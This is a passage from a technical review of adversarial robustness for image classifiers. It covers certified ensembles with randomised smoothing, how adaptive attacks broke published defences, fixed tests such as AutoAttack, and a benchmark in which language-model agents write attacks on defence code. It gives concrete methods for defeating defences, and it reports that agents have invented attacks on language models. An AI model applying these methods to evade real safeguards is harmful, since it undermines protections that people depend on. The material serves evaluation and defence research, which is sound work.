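| Adversarial training under noise | 1 | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial training under noise | 10 | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

Averaging helps most when the single network is least steady. At a radius of 1.0, it adds eight points to networks trained on noisy images alone, but less than three to networks trained with either of the better methods. Changing a single network's training method adds 14 or 15 points, far more than averaging ten copies of it does.

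These experiments also compare ensembles with a larger single network, which most work on ensembles does not do. When trained on noisy images alone, three small ResNet-20 networks with 47% of the parameters of one ResNet-110 had a larger average certified radius. With consistency training, five small networks with 79% of the large network's parameters beat it. Adding networks also helped more than giving a single network more noisy copies, because extra copies only make the estimate of *p* more precise, while extra networks raise *p* itself. In one modelled example, using 50 networks raised the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many copies raised it by 28%.

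Running ten networks on 100,000 copies of each image takes a million predictions. Horváth and colleagues reduced this computation by fixing the required radius in advance, starting with 100 copies and adding more only when the result was unclear. They also skipped the remaining networks when the first five agreed. Together these steps made certification up to 67 times faster, with no loss of certified accuracy.

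Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, were less impressed by plain averaging. At a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 21.9% for one network to 24.2% for three. They then derived conditions for an ensemble to be robust. With equal weights, it is safe from a rival class at radius *r* if

length of the average gradient ≤ (average margin)/r − βr

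The margin is the correct class's lead over the rival, the gradient is how fast that lead changes with the pixels, and β limits how quickly the gradient can change. Large margins among the members increase the right side of the inequality, while member gradients that point in different directions partly cancel out, which reduces the left side. Every robust ensemble must also satisfy a second inequality, which has a plus sign before βr.

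The same reasoning led earlier researchers to train for diverse gradients, but this condition adds a limit on curvature, β. Ordinary networks have no useful value of β. Averaging a network's probabilities over Gaussian noise guarantees that β is at most 2/σ², or 8 when σ is 0.5. Even then the condition is strict. With an average margin of 0.6 and a radius of 0.2, the average gradient can have a length of at most 3 − 1.6 = 1.4. At a radius of 0.3 this maximum is negative, so no gradient can meet the condition.

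Yang and colleagues therefore used the theorem to design the training and ordinary randomised smoothing to provide the certificate. Their method adds one loss term that rewards diverse gradients and another that rewards large margins. It raised certified accuracy for three networks from 24.2% to 30.3% at a radius of 1.5, and from 16.0% to 20.3% at 2.0. Better attacks often removed the robustness that diversity training produced without a certificate, but they cannot reduce certified accuracy.

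### CEAR

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines certified smoothing with older ideas about hiding gradients. Its five networks learn from a teacher network's softened probabilities, at temperatures from 2 to 6. Each network can also train with a different amount of noise, up to half above or below a base level. The system combines the networks either by weighting them by their certified accuracy or by taking the geometric median, the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the five networks' outputs. It then uses the whole ensemble as the base classifier for randomised smoothing, so the usual theorem applies.

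On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0 and a radius of 1.0, the weighted version of CEAR had a certified accuracy of 20%, compared with 11% for a single smoothed network and 16% for SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, the geometric median version, which gave all five networks the same amount of noise, had 51%, compared with 37% for the single network and 46% for SWEEN. Varying the noise is therefore not always an improvement. It helped mainly at large radii and high noise levels.

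These results do not show that CEAR outperforms earlier work. Sadig and colleagues compared it only with SWEEN and the basic method from 2019. At σ = 0.5, CEAR's best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 25%, whereas Horváth and colleagues had reached 36% with a single network of the same architecture and better training. The test images may differ, but probably not enough to explain an 11-point gap.

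A few entries in CEAR's results also look wrong. On TinyImageNet, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% at a radius of 0.4 to 9% at 0.5, but by definition certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, CEAR has 5% at a radius of 2.0. Every other entry for that noise level is zero at this radius, apparently because there are too few noisy copies to certify a radius that large.

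Sadig and colleagues also claim that the varied noise and temperatures obscure the gradients and so make attacks harder. In their test on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, attacks succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR, 60% against SWEEN and 97% against a single network. But each attack on an ensemble targeted one of its networks, and the test measured how often it also fooled the others, whereas the single network was attacked directly. The ensemble figures therefore measure transfer between members. An attacker with the weights would instead attack all five networks together and average the gradients over the noise. Sadig and colleagues acknowledge that defences based on obscured gradients can give a false sense of security. The certificate holds whether or not the gradients are obscured, so it does not support this part of the design.

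### What a certificate does not cover

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only ℓ2 distances, and that researchers have had to modify it for other distance measures. Most results for ensembles and mixed classifiers allow ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. To cover all of these on CIFAR-10, a smoothed classifier needs an ℓ2 radius of at least 1.74. The best system Horváth and colleagues tested had a certified accuracy of 25% at a radius of 1.75. The best adversarially trained networks score about 75% under AutoAttack, but that is only an upper bound on their robust accuracy. The 25% is guaranteed, apart from a small risk of sampling error.

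The gap is wider for larger images. On ImageNet, changing every value of a 224-by-224 image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 6.1, but certified accuracy in the original experiments had fallen to 12% at a radius of 3.0. A sticker, a rotation or a change of lighting can also move an image far outside any of these radii. Horváth and colleagues warn that someone could misuse such certificates to persuade regulators that a system is safe under realistic conditions.

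A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If the base classifier classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a horse image as "deer", the system certifies "deer" with a large radius. Certified accuracy excludes such images because the test set has labels, but a system in use has no labels to check against.

Even inside the radius, an attacker may be able to stop the system from answering. The theorem guarantees that the original class stays the most probable one, but the system has to identify that class from a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used as few as 100 copies for everyday predictions, which took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. With that number, the system abstained on 12% of clean images. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 95% at σ = 0.5, which gives a certified radius of 0.82. An attack of length 0.8 could reduce that probability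 to 52%. With 100 copies, the system can't reliably tell 52% from 48%, so it would usually abstain. To guarantee an answer too, the defender has to certify a smaller radius, within which the correct class keeps a clear majority.

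## How adaptive attacks are designed, and how far AI agents can automate them

Most ensembles and detectors lack the robustness certificate that randomised smoothing provides, so the evidence for them consists of failed attacks. A failed attack is weak evidence if it was poorly suited to the defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they took from leading machine-learning conferences, including the ensembles ADP and EMPIR. The inventors of nearly all thirteen had already run adaptive attacks. Such tests were almost unknown in 2017 and accompanied about a third of new defences in 2018, so they had spread quickly, but their results were still unreliable.

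Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to represent different ideas and reported on all of them. Their attacks needed only existing techniques. The defences' inventors had mostly made mistakes in applying these techniques when they tested their own work, often by reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Researchers behind twelve of the defences confirmed the new results.

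### Matching the loss to the goal

The evaluator first reads the defence's paper and source code to find the components the defence relies on most and reasons why the original attacks might have failed. The evaluator then writes a loss, runs a search and uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Where possible, the attack is plain PGD on the complete system, because every component added to the attack makes failures harder to diagnose.

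Much of the skill in designing an adaptive attack is in choosing the loss. A higher loss should always bring the attack closer to success. This was not true of many of the attacks that inventors ran on their own defences, so even the image with the highest loss could have failed to fool the system.

Asymmetrical adversarial training is a defence that is both an ensemble and a detector. For CIFAR-10 it uses ten detectors, one per class. The horse detector, for example, should give a high score to images of horses and a low score to everything else, even under attack. An ordinary classifier first labels the image, and the system rejects the image if the detector for that label scores it below a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to hold, because the design was simple and its inventors had tested it with a well-motivated adaptive attack.

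The inventors' attack first made the classifier give a wrong label. It then raised

max over i ≠ y of h_i(x′)

which is the highest score *h* from any detector except the one for the correct class *y*. But the system consults only the detector for the label that the classifier chose. Suppose the attack has changed "horse" to "truck", and the truck detector gives −2 while the deer detector gives 1. The attack can raise its loss from 1 to 3 by making the image look more like a deer. The system still rejects the image, because the truck score has not moved.

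The improved attack targets each of the nine wrong classes separately, with 100 PGD steps per class, and keeps the best result. For each target, it pushes the classifier towards that class until the class leads by a small margin, then raises only that class's detector score. At a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the attack reduced robust accuracy from the reported 30% to 11%.

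Another version of the defence has no separate classifier and takes its label from the detector with the highest score. The original evaluation used the same loss to attack it, but that loss can rise without changing the label, for instance when all ten scores rise together. An attack that targeted each wrong class in turn cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

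Tramèr and colleagues then checked whether their attack had stopped too early. Using 200 steps and ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They were also reassured because maximising a detector's score produced recognisable pictures of its class. That now looks like weak evidence, since "Ensemble everything everywhere" had a similar property and still failed.

### When the search gets stuck

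"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" (2019) presents a detector that runs two tests and flags an image that fails either. The noise test flags images whose class probabilities change too much when noise is added, which catches images close to the boundary between two classes. The step test attacks the image and flags it if changing the label takes too many steps, which catches images that an attacker has pushed far past the boundary. An image altered to pass one test therefore tends to fail the other.

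The inventors' adaptive attack added four loss terms together, and one of them probably swamped the rest. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler method. They made an adversarial image *x′* with high confidence, which could pass the noise test but not the step test, and blended it with the original image *x*:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

The attack then used binary search to find a value of α at which the blend passed both tests. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

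In the original results, at one budget, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% of the time with a loss based on logits. The gap was a clue that something was wrong, because the two rates usually differ by a few points at most. The inventors' code had left out the step in which PGD takes the sign of the gradient, so the attack barely changed the image when the classifier was confident.

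Another of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient doesn't reliably predict the loss even a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 and saw the loss fluctuate instead of climbing, which showed that the search was not working. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the defence from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%. The same architecture keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding k-winners-take-all had removed nearly all of the robustness, probably because the attack used in training could not reliably find adversarial examples either.

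### What a fixed test can cover

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and each one is different, so defences are hard to compare. Croce and colleagues argue that a fixed test is accurate enough if it is used only on certain kinds of model. For the kinds of model that RobustBench allows, AutoAttack almost always gives a lower robustness score than the model's developers reported.

The limits exclude models that would each require an evaluator to design a separate attack. If a model's outputs are random, its robust accuracy has no single definition, because it may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Many ensembles and detectors fall outside these limits.

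| Requirement | Examples that do not meet it |
|---|---|
| Generally nonzero gradients | Ensembles that count whole votes; detectors that reduce the number of colours |
| No randomness | A random choice among networks; randomised smoothing; "Ensemble everything everywhere" |
| No optimisation for each image | The consistency check that runs PGD on every input; the step test described above |
| A class for every image | Confidence thresholds; unions of detectors; ensembles that refuse when members disagree |

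Ensembles that average their members' outputs do meet the requirements, but as MORA showed, AutoAttack can still overestimate their robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues object to relying on any fixed test. They argue that for every attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack's creators had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences. On two of those four, it only partly succeeded, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely.

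AutoAttack, a fixed test, exposed most of the exaggerated robustness of k-winners-take-all. The defence's inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one network, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Its Square Attack component, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, a sign that the gradients were misleading. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. This case led them to add a warning about unreliable results to AutoAttack.

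The two groups disagree less than this suggests, since RobustBench also lists the results of adaptive attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues accept fixed tests as a sanity check. AutoAttack is a reasonable first test for an ensemble that averages its members' outputs, but not for a detector, because the attack doesn't take the detector's score into account.

### Robustness over a range of budgets

Fixed tests usually measure accuracy at one perturbation budget, but which of two models ranks higher can depend on the budget. For example, network A might classify 60% of images correctly at the usual budget of 8/255, compared with 55% for network B, but 15% at 16/255, compared with 30% for B. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

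Minimum-norm attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, look for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. The size of that perturbation is the image's distance, and the accuracy at any perturbation budget is the share of images whose distance is larger than the budget. If a network already misclassifies one of five images, and the others need changes of 3/255, 6/255, 10/255 and 14/255, its accuracy is 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255.

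No attack is the best on every image. Scionis and colleagues therefore ran a large pool of attacks and kept the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they also built smaller ensembles of attacks with a limit on queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network. A program built each ensemble step by step, giving more queries to whichever attack improved the result most per query. It scored the result as

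(S − A) / (S − F)

*A* is the area under the curve measured with the ensemble, and *F* is the area under the frontier. *S* is what the area would be if accuracy stayed at its clean level up to the budget where the frontier reaches zero. With S = 18, A = 9 and F = 8, the score is 0.9. A score of 1 means the ensemble did as well as the full pool.

The ensembles were tested on 13 defences that had not been used to build them. With 4,000 queries, the ℓ2 version matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the 13 at best, so they are not yet a full replacement. AutoAttack's rankings also changed considerably when the budget varied. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

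Measuring accuracy across the full range of perturbation budgets can also expose a weak attack. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy stays high at such budgets, the attack has missed adversarial examples that must exist. Tramèr and colleagues noticed a milder version of this in a defence that kept some of its measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 even at 25/255.

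The frontier is only the best result from a pool of existing attacks. If a defence causes all of them to miss adversarial examples, the ensemble can score 1 and still greatly overestimate robustness. For an unusual defence, someone has to design a new attack.

### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent built on a language model can read a defence's code, write an attack, look at the result and try again, much as a human evaluator does. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such agents succeed against 75 implementations of image defences. Fifty-one are research code from 46 papers, and the other 24 are published defences that a Google self-study course rewrote to make them easy to analyse.

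The agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of those images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy. Anyone can check a success by running the defence on the altered images.

| Agent | Teaching versions defeated | Research code defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
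| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the March 2025 version of the paper, in which Carlini and colleagues also recorded where the agents got stuck. They split the task into four steps because models that tried to write the whole attack at once defeated nothing. Of the 51 research implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form and computed gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack itself, in handling code that was never meant for others to reuse. No model defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

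A perfect score on the research code is probably impossible, since some of the defences are robust. One of these is TRADES, a form of adversarial training that has withstood many careful tests. The best agent reduced the accuracy of TRADES from 85.4% to 57.2%, but needed to bring it below 42.7% to succeed.

Other failures were clearly the agents' fault. The table compares the lowest accuracy any agent reached in the March 2025 tests with the results of human attackers, who sometimes attacked a different version of the same defence.

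| Defence | Without attack | Best agent | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 49.1% | 36.4% | 0% |
| Ensemble based on error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | below 5% |
| "Ensemble everything everywhere" | 85.2% | 83.7% | 11% |

The agents might have been able to copy some of these attacks, since the human results for the first three had been public since 2020, but Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the published attack paper did not improve its success rate much.

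These results are for models released by mid-2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scores almost certainly understate what agents can do now, but nobody appears to have published newer scores for this benchmark. *Claudini* (2026) provides evidence of progress on a related task, in which agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

### What cheap attacks would change

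In the March 2025 tests, an agent's attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At these prices, developers could run several agents against a defence before publishing it, and reviewers could ask to see the results. Leaderboards could also accept some of the systems they now exclude, since agents would write an attack for each one.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their argument concerned tools that run the same attack on every defence, and it applies less well to an agent that reads a defence's code and designs a new attack for it. Two of the four researchers, Tramèr and Carlini, later helped build the benchmark for such agents.

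Working code would become more important, because neither an agent nor a human can test a defence that doesn't run. While building the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues narrowed the literature down to 211 varied defences with public code, but could get the code from only 46 papers to run. Most of the rest still didn't run after a few hours' work, because of outdated libraries or missing instructions.

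A successful attack is strong evidence that a defence is weak, whoever designed the attack, because anyone can test the altered images on the defence. An agent's failed attack is harder to interpret, because the agent may have misread the code, used a poor loss function or stopped too soon. The failure is better evidence that the defence works if the agent usually defeats defences known to be weak.

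Suppose that 80 of 100 new defences are weak and 20 are robust. If an agent defeats 40% of the weak ones, 48 of them remain, and only 29% of the undefeated defences are robust. If it defeats 95%, four weak ones remain, and 83% of the undefeated defences are robust. Inventors who report a failed automated attack should therefore also run the same agent on similar defences that people have already broken, to show how often it defeats weak ones. Even a high success rate on those defences loses its value if the inventors keep adjusting their own defence until that agent fails, because the agent has then become another fixed test.

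### What to look for in a claim

- **An attack on the whole system.** It should target the detector and the rule that combines the networks, as well as the classifier.
- **A loss that matches success.** For a detector, the attack has to produce a wrong label and get that same label accepted.
- **Signs that the search finished.** More steps and restarts should barely change the result, and attacks that use transfer or no gradients should not beat the white-box attack.
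- **Results at several budgets.** Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing or below when the budget is very large.
- **The cost of refusals.** The claim should include the share of clean images rejected and explain whether refusing an attacked image counts as a success.
- **A fair comparison.** The alternative is a single adversarially trained network that uses the same total computation.
- **An outside test.** The code and weights should be public and should run, and someone other than the inventors should have tried to break the defence.
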